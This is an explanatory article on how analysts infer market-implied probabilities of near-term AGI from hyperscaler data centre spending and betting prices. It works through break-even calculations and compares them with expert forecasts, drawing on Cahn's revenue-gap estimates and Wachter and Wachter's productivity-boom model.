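# Market-implied and expert-stated probabilities of near-term artificial general intelligence

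## What a market-implied probability of AGI is

A market-implied probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an estimate of how likely investors think AGI is, which analysts infer from share prices, interest rates, betting contracts and technology companies' construction budgets. A stated probability is the number a researcher or forecaster gives when asked. AGI here means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, although authors' definitions differ in important ways.

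*'We could hit a wall'*, a Guardian article by Dan Milmo from January 2026, cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that spending on data centres, the buildings that house the chips used to train and run AI models, will reach $2.9 trillion by 2028. About half would come from the cash flow of hyperscalers, the very large data centre operators such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Accountants class this as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power equipment.

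In October 2025 David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, asked readers of *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* to imagine two probabilities of AGI. The market-implied probability depends on total data centre capital spending, and the science-implied probability depends on what scientists conclude when they reason from first principles. Cahn thought the two were moving apart, but testing that claim would take several years of data on spending and forecasts.

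Cahn inferred the market-implied probability by elimination. Companies were discussing data centres that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts, while ChatGPT brought in a little over $12 billion a year and Anthropic, a rival AI laboratory, a little over $5 billion. He argued that ordinary sales growth could not justify what the builders proposed for the next ten years, so only the pursuit of AGI could explain their strategy. He was referring mainly to Oracle, Meta and the data centre operator CoreWeave. He largely exempted Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were turning towards selling existing models. He did not put a number on either probability or specify a function for converting a dollar amount into a probability.

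The economist Servaas Storm (2025) also reads the spending as a bet on AGI. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* describes an industry that expects more data, chips and money to lead to AGI, and AGI to lead to rapid growth in profits. Storm is sure that the bet will fail, but a market-implied probability depends on whether the spending is a bet on AGI, not on whether it will succeed.

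*How likely is AGI in the next five years?*, a post by Alina Petrova on the Product Hunt forum, describes a Deutsche Bank report that also contrasts the view from "money" with the view from "science". Petrova doesn't give the report's title or say who made its estimates, so her post is evidence of little more than the idea's spread. Two researchers at the bank, Adrian Cox and Stefan Abrudan, did write a note on AI bubbles, which Morten Langer (2025) excerpts in *Deutsche Bank*. They distinguish between bubbles in valuations, in investment and in the technology itself. The distinction is useful here because companies can be overvalued even if they invest sensibly, and can overinvest in technology that works.

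### A contract that pays $1

The idea of an implied probability is clearest in a simple bet. Suppose that a contract pays $1 if AGI exists by a certain date and nothing otherwise, and that it trades at 20 cents. Someone who thinks the probability is 30% expects 30 cents from it on average and will want to buy. Someone who thinks the probability is 10% expects 10 cents and will want to sell. The price settles where the buying and the selling balance, and an observer can then read the probability from it:

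implied probability = price ÷ payoff = $0.20 ÷ $1.00 = 20%

The buyer's money earns no interest while the contract runs, so the price understates the probability. If safe investments pay 4% a year and the contract has five years to go, a certain dollar at the end is worth about 82 cents today, and a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 24% rather than 20%. Investors may also value a dollar more in one outcome than in the other, which requires an adjustment for risk. Finally, someone must decide whether the event has happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that forecasting platforms must write concrete criteria before anyone can bet on AGI. These criteria are usually narrower than the idea of AGI and therefore easier to meet, so the platforms' dates are probably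 too early as forecasts of AGI in the full sense.

With a data centre the difficulties are of another order, since it has no defined event, no fixed payoff and no deadline.

The owner of a data centre earns money if AGI arrives, but also if people merely use more chatbots, better search engines and more automated advertising. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst whom Milmo interviewed, thinks that most of the companies are spending for these ordinary reasons, and that nobody needs to believe in AGI to think generative AI is a very large business. Similarly, *AI in 2026*, published by Cahn's own firm, Sequoia Capital, predicts that hopes of a rapid takeoff will be disappointed but that AI will still transform the economy after much hard work. An investor with that outlook could finance many data centres.

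The implied probability depends just as much on the payoff. A contract that resembled a data centre might have an uncertain payoff, or pay something even without AGI. If the contract still costs 20 cents and reasonable guesses of its payoff under AGI run from 50 cents to $4, the implied probability could be anywhere from 40% down to 5%. If it pays $1 with AGI and 15 cents without, the buyer needs only enough chance of AGI to cover the missing 5 cents, so the implied probability is just under 6%. If it pays 20 cents without AGI, even a buyer who gives AGI no chance can pay the price, so the price contains no information about AGI.

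Much of the disagreement between Cahn and Evans is about the size of that smaller payment. Cahn's argument by elimination works if, without AGI, data centres would earn far less than they cost. If Evans is right that they could cover their cost through advertising, software and other ordinary business, the argument fails, and nobody can infer a probability of AGI from the spending without first estimating what that business is worth.

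Unlike a contract, a data centre has no settlement date, but it has something like a soft deadline because its equipment loses value. This is why Cahn finds it tenuous to argue that computing power is worth stockpiling whatever happens with AGI. A company that fills a building with chips in 2026 gains little from AGI in 2045 unless it has replaced the chips by then. How soft the deadline is depends on how long the hardware keeps generating revenue, which the analyst has to assume.

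Economists use the term "revealed preference" for this general method of inferring what people believe or want from what they do. Its weakness is that actions depend on both the probability of an event and the stakes, and an observer who sees only the action cannot separate the two. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may think it unlikely but be wearing an expensive suit. The $1 contract states its stakes, but people can disagree about the stakes for a data centre.

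### Which event, and by when

Cahn's essay doesn't define AGI, though at one point he mentions a "godlike intelligence". Milmo uses the term for systems that reach human-level intelligence across an array of tasks and can replace people in white-collar jobs such as accountancy and law. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, which is close to the definition at the start of this section.

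Transformative AI means AI that greatly changes living standards or human survival, whether or not it meets anyone's definition of AGI. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 to describe AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later writers have often used a tenfold acceleration of economic growth as the test. AI could meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, a system might do most office work competently but raise growth only modestly for years, because firms are slow to reorganise. A system that falls well short of general competence might still be very dangerous in one field, such as biology.

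The wording of the question alone can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though a casual reader might take the two descriptions for the same thing.

Part of that gap comes from the difference between a capability and its use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A system with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Firms then put it into widely used products, and later it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will exist, while economists forecast its effects. After American factories began adopting electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors took two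 to four decades to appear. Software may spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own adoption.

The owner of a data centre earns little from AGI unless customers pay to use it while the building is still worth running. A probability that an analyst infers from capex is therefore closer to the probability that AGI is in profitable use than to the probability that it exists. Other things being equal, it should be lower than the probability that AGI exists by the same date. A researcher's forecast of the capability is about a different event, even when the analyst and the researcher both say "AGI".

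"Near-term" has no fixed meaning either, and a probability of AGI means little without a date. If the yearly chance is constant, a 20% chance within five years is about 4.4% a year, while a 20% chance within twenty-five years is about 0.9% a year. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told Milmo that many of the people investing trillions expect advances to continue at about the current pace. Someone can expect that and still be unsure whether the pace leads to AGI in 2029 or in 2040.

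The end of 2030 is a convenient common date. The largest spending estimates run to about that year: $5 trillion of planned data centre investment between 2026 and 2030 in Storm, and a possible total of $4 trillion by 2030 in the Deutsche Bank extracts. The date also suits the boldest forecasts. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the foremost AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. Many forecasts use other dates, and converting a probability for 2035 into one for 2030 requires an assumption about how the probability is spread over the years between.

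### Whose belief

"The market" in "market-implied" covers several groups of people who make different decisions and stand to gain different things.

When a hyperscaler pays for a data centre out of its own cash flow, a few executives decide how much to build, and no outsider has to agree that the project is sound. Google alone generated $48 billion of operating cash in the third quarter of 2025, according to the extracts in Langer. Capital expenditure is thus mainly evidence about what managers believe or want, and the money they commit belongs largely to their shareholders.

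Shareholders own what is left after a company has paid everyone else, so they would gain a great deal if AGI made their company much more profitable. But they cannot bet on that alone, because a share in Alphabet, for example, is also a share in search advertising. Milmo reports that seven large technology companies make up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, up from 20% at the start of the decade. Anyone who buys the whole index therefore puts more than a third of their money into those seven, whether or not they have a view about AI.

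Lenders are in a different position, and they matter more as the build-out outgrows the companies' own cash. Meta borrowed $29 billion from private credit funds, which lend outside the ordinary banking system, for a data centre in Louisiana. The bank JP Morgan estimates that AI-related sectors account for about 15% of the American debt that rating agencies consider relatively safe. A lender receives at most the principal and interest, even if the borrower builds AGI and becomes the richest company in history, so the lender has to judge only whether the borrower will be able to pay. Some securities depend more narrowly on the rent that technology companies pay to the owners of data centres. Lending at a modest interest rate shows confidence in the borrower or the tenant, and Meta's lenders could have that confidence because of its advertising business.

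AGI would matter to buyers of government bonds mainly through its effect on growth and future interest rates. They have no stake in any particular data centre, so they could care a great deal about whether AGI arrives without caring what happens to Oracle.

These groups can disagree with one another. Cahn suspected that researchers were increasingly unsure how computing power turns into better models, and that Wall Street was slow to notice. If he was right, capex figures and bond prices from the same month reflect different beliefs, and averaging them into one "market view" produces an estimate that nobody holds.

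### Investment as a forecast

RAND's case for taking the spending seriously starts with the cost of being wrong. In their chapter on forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues give "The Market Weight Signal" its own section, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets, projections from computing power and trend extrapolation. Their summary counts capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value for the near term. They describe it as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game" and list it alongside trends in computing power and scaling laws, the regular relation between a model's performance and the resources used to train it.

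A company that orders a data centre implicitly forecasts what customers will want when it opens and what AI will be able to do by then. The company loses money if that forecast is badly wrong, whereas a researcher who answers a survey loses nothing by being wrong and may answer quite differently if the question is reworded. Investors also have reason to pay for good information before they commit, and some of them see unreleased models.

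It is less clear how strong the argument is. Sarma and colleagues synthesized existing literature. Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed and checked the work. Sarma and colleagues did not study investors' beliefs, so their phrase gives a reason to pay attention to investment but does not show how well investment predicts. They also think financial incentives do not always promote accuracy.

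Cahn's view also conflicts directly with RAND's over the word "informed". Cahn doubts whether investors understand that they may be paying to stockpile computing power, and people who don't understand a bet can't reveal a considered probability by making it. RAND's argument requires people who both understand the technology and stand to lose their own money. Executives at the hyperscalers probably know the technology well, but most of the money at risk belongs to other people. Outside shareholders risk their own savings but mostly know much less. The best candidates are founders who still own large stakes in the companies they run.

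## The break-even calculation for data centre spending

The bet on a $1 contract extends to a data centre once someone puts three amounts on it. Let C be the cost of building it, V0 its worth to the owner if AGI doesn't arrive in time to matter, and V1 its worth if AGI does. V0 and V1 are present values, which means that the analyst has already discounted later earnings at the return investors require. An owner who gives AGI a probability p expects a value of p × V1 + (1 − p) × V0, and the project pays for itself on average when that sum is at least C. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

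p = (C − V0) ÷ (V1 − V0)

The numerator is the loss without AGI, and the denominator is the extra value that AGI brings. For the earlier contract that pays 15 cents without AGI, the fraction is 5 ÷ 85.

The amounts below are in trillions of dollars. They are illustrations, not estimates.

| Cost (C) | Value without AGI (V0) | Value with AGI (V1) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 4 | 9% |
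| 1 | 0.7 | 20 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 44% |
| 1 | 1 or more | any higher value | none |

A trillion dollars of spending can have a break-even probability of 44% or 1.6%, depending on the values assumed for V0 and V1. A larger payoff from AGI justifies the spending at a lower probability, so raising V1 from 4 to 20 cuts the break-even probability to about a sixth. In the last row, ordinary business covers the cost, so the spending is not evidence about the probability of AGI. V0 is an average over every future without AGI, including those in which AI falls a little short of AGI and sells extremely well.

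The break-even probability is the lowest probability that a company could assign to AGI and still expect building to be profitable. In the first row, a company would build whether it thought AGI 10% or 90% likely. According to economic theory, a company should keep building until its last data centre only just breaks even, at which point the break-even probability for that data centre equals the company's own estimate. This holds only if nothing else stops the company first, and chips, electricity and construction crews have all been scarce. Treating the break-even probability as a minimum also assumes that the company does not expect to lose money. A company that builds because it fears its rivals may think AGI less likely than the break-even probability.

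V1 is harder to estimate than V0, partly because it is the value to this particular investor, not the value of AGI to the world. The blogger Sergey, in *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, multiplies his guesses at what has to go right: a 70% chance that today's companies reach AGI by 2040, 20% that the investor has picked the right laboratory, 80% that humanity survives, 90% that money still matters, and 20% that governments let shareholders keep enough of the gains. The product is about 2%. V1 already assumes AGI, so the 70% drops out and about 3% remains. If AGI were worth a quadrillion dollars, a figure Sergey floats, the investor's expected share would be about $29 trillion. Sergey admits his guesses are rough, and a company that rents computers to several laboratories doesn't have to pick the right one. Still, V1 can be a small fraction of the value of AGI and remain large compared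 with the cost of a data centre.

### Cahn's $600 billion question

Analysts usually start with how much customers would have to pay to justify the spending, which is easier to estimate. The best-known version is Cahn's *AI's $200B Question*, published by Sequoia Capital in September 2023. It starts from the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia was on course to sell $50 billion of GPUs a year. Each dollar spent on a GPU requires about another dollar to run it in a data centre, which brings the total to $100 billion. The businesses that use the computing power also need a margin, so their customers must pay about $200 billion.

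Cahn repeated the sum in June 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*. He gives the two multipliers and the result, from which the other amounts follow:

- Nvidia's forecast annual sales: about $150 billion
- × 2 for energy, buildings, backup generators and the rest of the data centre: $300 billion
- × 2 so that the businesses using the chips earn a 50% gross margin: $600 billion

He then compared the total with the revenue he thought possible, assuming $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla, or $70 billion in all. He had estimated the shortfall at $125 billion in 2023, and his new estimate was $500 billion, even after he added a few more companies to the list.

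The $600 billion is the total revenue required over the life of the equipment, though Tom's Hardware reported it as what the industry must earn every year. Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, describes his method as giving the lifetime revenue that one year of capex requires. The annual and lifetime figures are equal only if companies repeat the same outlay every year. If they bought once and the chips lasted five years, $600 billion would come to $120 billion a year.

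In his July 2026 update, Cahn puts the requirement at $1.5 trillion for that year's spending and roughly $3 trillion for all spending since ChatGPT appeared. He also gets $1.5 trillion by doubling the roughly $750 billion that most forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026. He thinks the Nvidia method will increasingly underestimate the requirement, because it omits chips from other designers, such as Google, and because more expensive memory has made chips a smaller share of the total cost.

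In *The 12x Bet on AI*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) calculates that data centre owners need $180 billion of revenue a year, assuming $431 billion of AI capex spread over five years, 5% interest and a 60% gross margin. That is $900 billion over five years, close to the $862 billion that Cahn's doubling would give. If the chips are obsolete after three years, the requirement rises to $276 billion a year. Tunguz leaves out the value of AI that companies use internally, in search, recommendations and their own engineering, and this value would count towards V0.

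Neither calculation contains a probability. Cahn's gives the revenue needed to earn back the spending, and AGI becomes relevant only when someone argues that ordinary products can't bring in that much, as he did in October 2025. Nine months later the required revenue was much higher, but he also wrote that AI coding had opened a clearer path to earning the money back, and he cited a rumour that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $60 billion. In the formula, both C and V0 had risen, so the break-even probability could have moved either way.

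### The user cost of the capital stock

Cahn's second doubling has to cover operating costs and profit together, and he doesn't specify a return for investors. Economists would instead calculate the user cost of capital, which is what an asset must earn each year to cover its depreciation and the return its investors require. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, supply the ingredients. They add up actual and projected capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from 2024 to 2027 and get $2.45 trillion. Their formal model, which uses this total to estimate a jump in productivity, implies that about $1.67 trillion of working capital is left after depreciation. With their required return of 15% and depreciation of 25% a year, the annual requirement is:

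$1.67 trillion × (0.15 + 0.25) = about $667 billion

Of the $667 billion, about $417 billion replaces value that the equipment loses, and $250 billion is the investors' return. The full amount is what is left after the owners pay for electricity, staff and other running costs, so their revenue must be higher.

All three inputs are open to dispute. The 25% depreciation rate corresponds to a useful life of about four years. Microsoft and Alphabet assume six years for servers in their accounts. Amazon also moved to six, then went back to five for some equipment in 2025 because AI technology was changing so quickly. Wachter and Wachter cite estimates of only two to three years for AI chips in heavy use. However, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) attributes about a third of a data centre's cost to buildings and power supply, which last much longer, and two thirds to computing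 equipment. Wachter and Wachter use this split to derive an alternative depreciation rate of 15%.

Suppose depreciation is 15% and investors accept a return of 8%, which is below the 10% to 25% range that Wachter and Wachter take from the asset manager Vanguard. More of the equipment then survives, about $2.1 trillion, but each dollar of it has to earn only 23 cents a year, so the requirement falls to roughly $480–500 billion.

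The estimate of the capital stock depends partly on the model's assumption that the whole expansion happens at the start of the period. The companies actually buy most of the equipment late, so it has less time to lose value. If each year's purchases depreciate at 25% a year starting the following year, about $1.97 trillion of capital remains and the break-even requirement is nearly $790 billion.

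A larger correction goes the other way, lowering the earnings required. The $1.67 trillion includes $620 billion of capital that Wachter and Wachter assume the companies already had before the boom, and that presumably already earned enough from search, advertising, shopping and cloud services. Only the additional capital, roughly $1.05 trillion, needs new earnings, which come to about $420 billion a year at 40%. Comparing the full $667 billion with new AI revenue alone therefore overstates how much AI needs to earn.

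### Whether the earnings require AGI

Suppose nevertheless that the whole $667 billion has to come from AI. The most obvious source is employers who spend less on wages, or get more done for the same wages, and pay part of the gain to AI suppliers. If data centre owners keep a third of the gain, it has to total $2 trillion a year. If AI can help with work that earns 59% of American wages, or about $8.5 trillion a year, the gain has to equal 24% of those wages. A 24% productivity gain within a few years would be extraordinary, so one might conclude that companies investing on this scale expect AGI soon.

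A gain of $2 trillion would be far more than some economists expect. Daron Acemoglu, whom Wachter and Wachter cite, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, or output for given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.7% over ten years. The required gain is about 6% of American GDP, nearly nine times as much. But Acemoglu's estimate is one of the lowest, and a company can reject it without believing in AGI. The required gain is also only about 14% of all American wages, far short of the "most" in the definition of AGI.

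The 59% is uncertain too. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) used language models to classify 23,850 pairs of tasks and activities across 923 occupations, and put 40.2% of American labour time within the current cognitive reach of AI. Parshall has also summarised the work as showing that AI can reach over half of task time, so the share evidently depends on what counts as reach. If the relevant share of wages is 40%, the required gain on those wages rises from 24% to about 35%, while the $2 trillion stays the same.

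Published estimates of the value that AI short of AGI could deliver fall on both sides of $2 trillion. According to Fortune (2025), researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that existing systems could already do work worth about $1.2 trillion in wages, or 11.7% of the American total. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Digital Planet at Tufts University, estimates that American workers could lose between $200 billion and $1.5 trillion of income to AI, depending on how fast firms adopt it. Marketing AI Institute's *New Data Reveals 11.7% of the US Workforce Is Already Exposed* cites a higher estimate from the consultancy McKinsey, of $2.9 trillion of value a year by 2030. According to Ozimek's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* (2025), McKinsey thinks this needs no further breakthroughs, provided that companies reorganise their work. Some of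 McKinsey's total comes from robots, but software agents account for 44 of the 57 percentage points of working hours that it considers automatable, and a proportional share of the $2.9 trillion would be about $2.2 trillion.

These estimates can stand in for V0. If data centres that earn $667 billion a year are worth what they cost, data centres that earn $400 billion are worth 0.6 of their cost. For V1, suppose that AGI takes over 56% of American wage work, or about $8 trillion a year. If data centres earn a third of that, they earn four times the required amount, so V1 is 4. The last column below is again an illustration, because these studies measure what AI could do or what workers could lose, and none forecasts what data centres will earn.

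| Estimate of annual gains without AGI | Owners' one-third share | V0, with cost = 1 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion (Digital Planet, low end) | $67 billion | 0.10 | 23% |
| $1.2 trillion (MIT and Oak Ridge) | $400 billion | 0.60 | 12% |
| $1.5 trillion (Digital Planet, high end) | $500 billion | 0.75 | 8% |
| $2.9 trillion (McKinsey) | $967 billion | 1.45 | none |

Executives who believed McKinsey's estimate could approve all of the spending even if they thought AGI was impossible, while those who believed the low estimate from Tufts would need to give AGI a probability of at least 23% to justify the same spending. If the new equipment needs only $420 billion a year to break even, the MIT and Oak Ridge estimate comes within about $20 billion of covering it without any AGI.

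The assumption that owners keep a third of the gain matters even more than these estimates. A third is generous by historical standards, and Cahn argued in 2024 that computing power is becoming a commodity rented by the hour. Without one or a few dominant sellers, competition should push its price down towards the cost of running the machines. If the owners keep only a tenth, the total gain has to be $6.7 trillion, or 79% of the wages that AI can help with, which does begin to look like AGI. But competition would also reduce the earnings from AGI. With a tenth in place of a third, V1 in the example falls from 4 to 1.2, V0 on the MIT and Oak Ridge estimate falls to 0.18, and the break-even probability rises from 12% to about 80%. It seems much more likely that the companies expect to keep more than a tenth than that they are 80% sure of AGI. An outsider who sees only the spending can't tell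 whether the companies are confident about AGI or about their market power.

Comparing the requirement with American wages alone also makes it look harder to meet than it is, because the companies sell AI services worldwide.

The ordinary case could still fail if adoption takes too long. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) suggests that in jobs making up more than a quarter of American employment, AI could do between 90% and 99% of the work with minimal oversight. Actual use is far behind. The MIT and Oak Ridge researchers found adoption concentrated in technology work worth about $211 billion in pay, less than a fifth of what they thought possible. Anthropic reported that language models could in theory take on 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while its own model, Claude, actually covered 33%.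 Adoption will rise, but the chips lose value while their owners wait. AllianceBernstein's *AI Capex* (2025) identifies this as the main worry, ahead of valuations. Much of the chips' life may pass before investors learn whether the revenue is coming.

Slow adoption therefore lowers V0 no matter how capable the AI is. It probably lowers V1 too, since firms would also have to reorganise before they could benefit from AGI.

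### What capex figures contain

Companies report their capex, but not all of it is for AI, so C is less certain than it may look. In February 2026, Amazon said it expected to invest about $200 billion that year and listed AI, chips, robotics and satellites among the reasons. It also builds warehouses. Wachter and Wachter note that their totals include retail logistics, offices and older cloud services.

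Assets of this kind do not change the break-even probability if the analyst treats them consistently. The first illustration has a cost of 1, V0 of 0.7 and V1 of 4. Suppose warehouses worth what they cost contribute 0.2 to each of these figures. Removing them from all three leaves the break-even probability at 9%. An analyst who counts the warehouses in the cost but includes only AI earnings in V0 and V1 gets 15%.

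Companies' capex figures are hard to compare because they treat leases differently. Microsoft's includes some leased equipment, and Meta's includes the principal it repays on certain leases, while those of Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle include neither. A company that rents computing power from a specialist such as CoreWeave records the payments as running costs, and the capex appears in CoreWeave's accounts. Wachter and Wachter estimate that CoreWeave, xAI and three smaller firms spent about $40 billion in 2025 on top of the five companies' total. Some of Oracle's customers pay in advance for their chips or bring their own. Wachter and Wachter estimate that, at the peak of construction, the equipment in Oracle's data centres could be worth 1.3 to 2 times what its reported capex suggests. Those customers bear the risk on the chips they prepay for or supply, so any belief inferred from that spending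 is theirs rather than Oracle's.

Estimates of spending differ even for a completed year. Wachter and Wachter count $381 billion for their five companies in 2025, while *Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' AI capex that year at $431 billion. Both figures are worldwide. Analysts often divide such totals by American GDP, which overstates the share of the American economy that goes into AI to the extent that the companies build abroad.

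Spending can also rise because of higher prices, without adding computing power. In April 2026 Meta raised its planned spending for the year by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, and attributed the increase mainly to more expensive components. The effect on the implied probability depends on why prices rose. If C goes from 1 to 1.1 in the first illustration while V0 and V1 stay the same, the break-even probability rises from 9% to 12%, so a decision to buy anyway implies a higher minimum probability. If chips cost more because customers are desperate for computing power, rents rise too. V0 then increases along with C, and the probability may not change.

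The last difficulty is that most of the money in the user-cost calculation had not yet been spent when Wachter and Wachter published in June 2026. Annual reports cover 2024 and 2025, which account for about a quarter of the $2.45 trillion. The $755 billion for 2026 comes from management forecasts, except for Microsoft's share, which comes from analysts' compilations because the company's filings give no annual figure. The $1.09 trillion for 2027 is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, based on signed contracts, leases and statements about demand. None of the five companies had given formal guidance for that year.

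Announced spending is weaker evidence of a company's beliefs than money already spent, because the company can delay or cancel a planned data centre if demand disappoints. Sequoia Capital predicted that many projects would fall behind schedule in 2026. Plans backed by signed leases or purchase commitments are much harder to abandon. By March 2026 Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had yet to begin, mostly for data centres, and Alphabet had purchase commitments of $332.4 billion, mainly for technical infrastructure.

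## A formal estimate from the spending of five firms

Wachter and Wachter collected their spending figures for an economic model, which they published in June 2026 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation that circulates papers before peer review. Jessica Wachter teaches finance at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan works at the investment firm Point72. They estimate that AI must have become about 2.7 times more productive for $2.45 trillion of capital expenditure between 2024 and 2027 to be worthwhile.

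That number is the size of an improvement, not a probability. The paper contains two probabilities, neither of which comes from the spending: a 50% yearly chance of further improvements around the end of the decade and a 4% yearly chance after that.

### How the model works

The economy in the model has two sectors, AI and everything else. A sector's output Y depends on its capital K, which for AI means data centres and chips, and on its productivity z:

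Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Workers are included in z rather than entered separately, so a rise in AI productivity has the same effect as a larger workforce in that sector.

In any year the AI sector has a boom with probability p. The other sector never has one. A boom multiplies productivity z by e^ξ, where ξ is the boom's log size. A log size of 1 multiplies productivity by 2.7, 2 by 7.4, and 3 by 20.

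Wachter and Wachter adapted this set-up from research on rare disasters. In the earlier models, a disaster destroys machines and productivity in the same proportion, so the surviving machines are as profitable as before and companies have no reason to invest more or less. By contrast, an AI boom raises productivity without creating any data centres, so companies own much less capital than they would like and hurry to buy more.

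Each year the firms choose how much capital to hold the next year, before they know whether a boom will come. Each additional data centre earns less than the one before, and they stop adding them when one more would only just cover its user cost. The capital they want is therefore proportional to z, so if productivity rises to 2.7 times its earlier level, they want 2.7 times as much capital. The return investors require affects desired capital by the same factor before and after the boom, so it cancels out of the comparison, and Wachter and Wachter can estimate the size of the boom without knowing it.

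### From $2.45 trillion to 2.7 times

Wachter and Wachter assume that the boom took companies by surprise before 2024 and that they have been catching up with their spending since then. Capex at the five companies was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, so the paper also assumes that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced depreciated equipment. At 25% annual depreciation, the companies then had $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Let B be the factor by which the boom multiplies productivity, and therefore the capital the companies want.

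- In the first year, 75% of the old capital survives, and the companies must buy enough to reach B times the old amount. This costs (B − 0.75) × $620 billion.
- In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new, larger stock. Together this costs 0.75B × $620 billion.
- The total, (1.75B − 0.75) × $620 billion, must equal the $2,452 billion that the companies have spent or are expected to spend from 2024 to 2027.

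Solving for B:

B = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The model's timing is clearly wrong. In it, the companies spend about $1.2 trillion in 2024 and $417 billion in each of the next three years. They actually spent $226 billion in 2024 and buy most of the equipment later, which leaves more capital at the end. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter estimate that moving the catch-up to the end of the period would raise the boom to between 3.4 and 5.0 times. The low end looks more realistic, because 5.0 requires almost no depreciation. If each year's purchases start to depreciate the following year, $1.97 trillion of them remains, and adding what survives of the original $620 billion gives 3.5 times the starting amount.

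Longer-lived equipment has the opposite effect. If capital depreciates at 15% a year, the companies started with $1,033 billion rather than $620 billion, and the same formula gives 2.2. Wachter and Wachter report this result but keep 2.7 in their alternative calculation, because they regard the boom as a real change in productivity that should not depend on depreciation conventions. Their reason is not very convincing, since the 2.7 also comes from a depreciation assumption.

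The starting capital also includes assets unrelated to AI, which is one reason the Federal Reserve (2026) considers the level of hyperscaler capex hard to interpret. If only half of the $155 billion in 2022 was for AI and the other half stayed constant, the AI part would have grown from a much smaller base, and the formula would give 4.4.

Wachter and Wachter also do a separate calculation for each company, assuming that it expects to be the only one left in 2027 and that its equipment is useful only for its own AI.

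| Company | Capex in 2022 ($ billion) | Capex 2024–2027 ($ billion) | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 times |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 times |
| All five | 155 | 2,452 | 2.7 times |

Oracle's result is higher than Amazon's partly because Oracle had little capital in 2022, while Amazon already had a great deal, some of it in warehouses. A small supplier that expects to win customers from larger ones will also invest heavily relative to its size, even if it expects no improvement in the technology. The gap therefore does not show that Oracle's managers are three times as optimistic about AI as Amazon's. Oracle's capex in 2022 was $4.5 billion, and using this figure instead of the rounded 5 raises its result from 6.1 to 6.7.

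### Whether the boom has happened

The 2.7 figure applies to AI capital, not to the whole economy. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter suggests that readers on X may have misunderstood this. The AI sector starts at about 3% of output. A 2.7-fold boom raises the sector's output by 93% at once, and the rest of the increase comes as companies add capital. The sector then makes up 8% of the economy, and GDP is about 5% higher than it would be without the boom. She compares the yearly effect with that of the 1990s information technology boom.

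If the boom came before 2024, some of the gain should already be visible. In the model, a 93% increase in 3% of the economy immediately adds nearly 3% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom is not yet in the productivity data. They note that part of the gain has to wait for new capital, but this delay explains only about half of the missing GDP.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of productivity that excludes the effect of working existing people and equipment harder. The measure rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, though one year of data can't rule out an earlier gain. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* is more open to the possibility that AI is starting to contribute to a rise in American productivity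 growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, even if other causes began the rise.

The evidence is too mixed to show that a boom has occurred. Wachter and Wachter infer the boom that managers believe has occurred, and they say managers could be wrong. Managers might also be buying capital for a boom they expect but have not yet seen.

### A past boom or a future one

In the model, companies want more capital as soon as a boom becomes likely, because they must choose their capital before they learn whether it has come. The amount they want is proportional to

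z × [1 − p + p × e^(2ξ/3)]^(3/2)

With no chance of a boom, the square bracket equals 1. It grows if the boom becomes more likely or its expected size increases. Wachter and Wachter set p to about zero both before and after the first boom, so the bracket stays at about 1 and the rise in z accounts for all of the additional capital. Their general formula for the rise in capital includes both causes, and the spending figures can't separate them.

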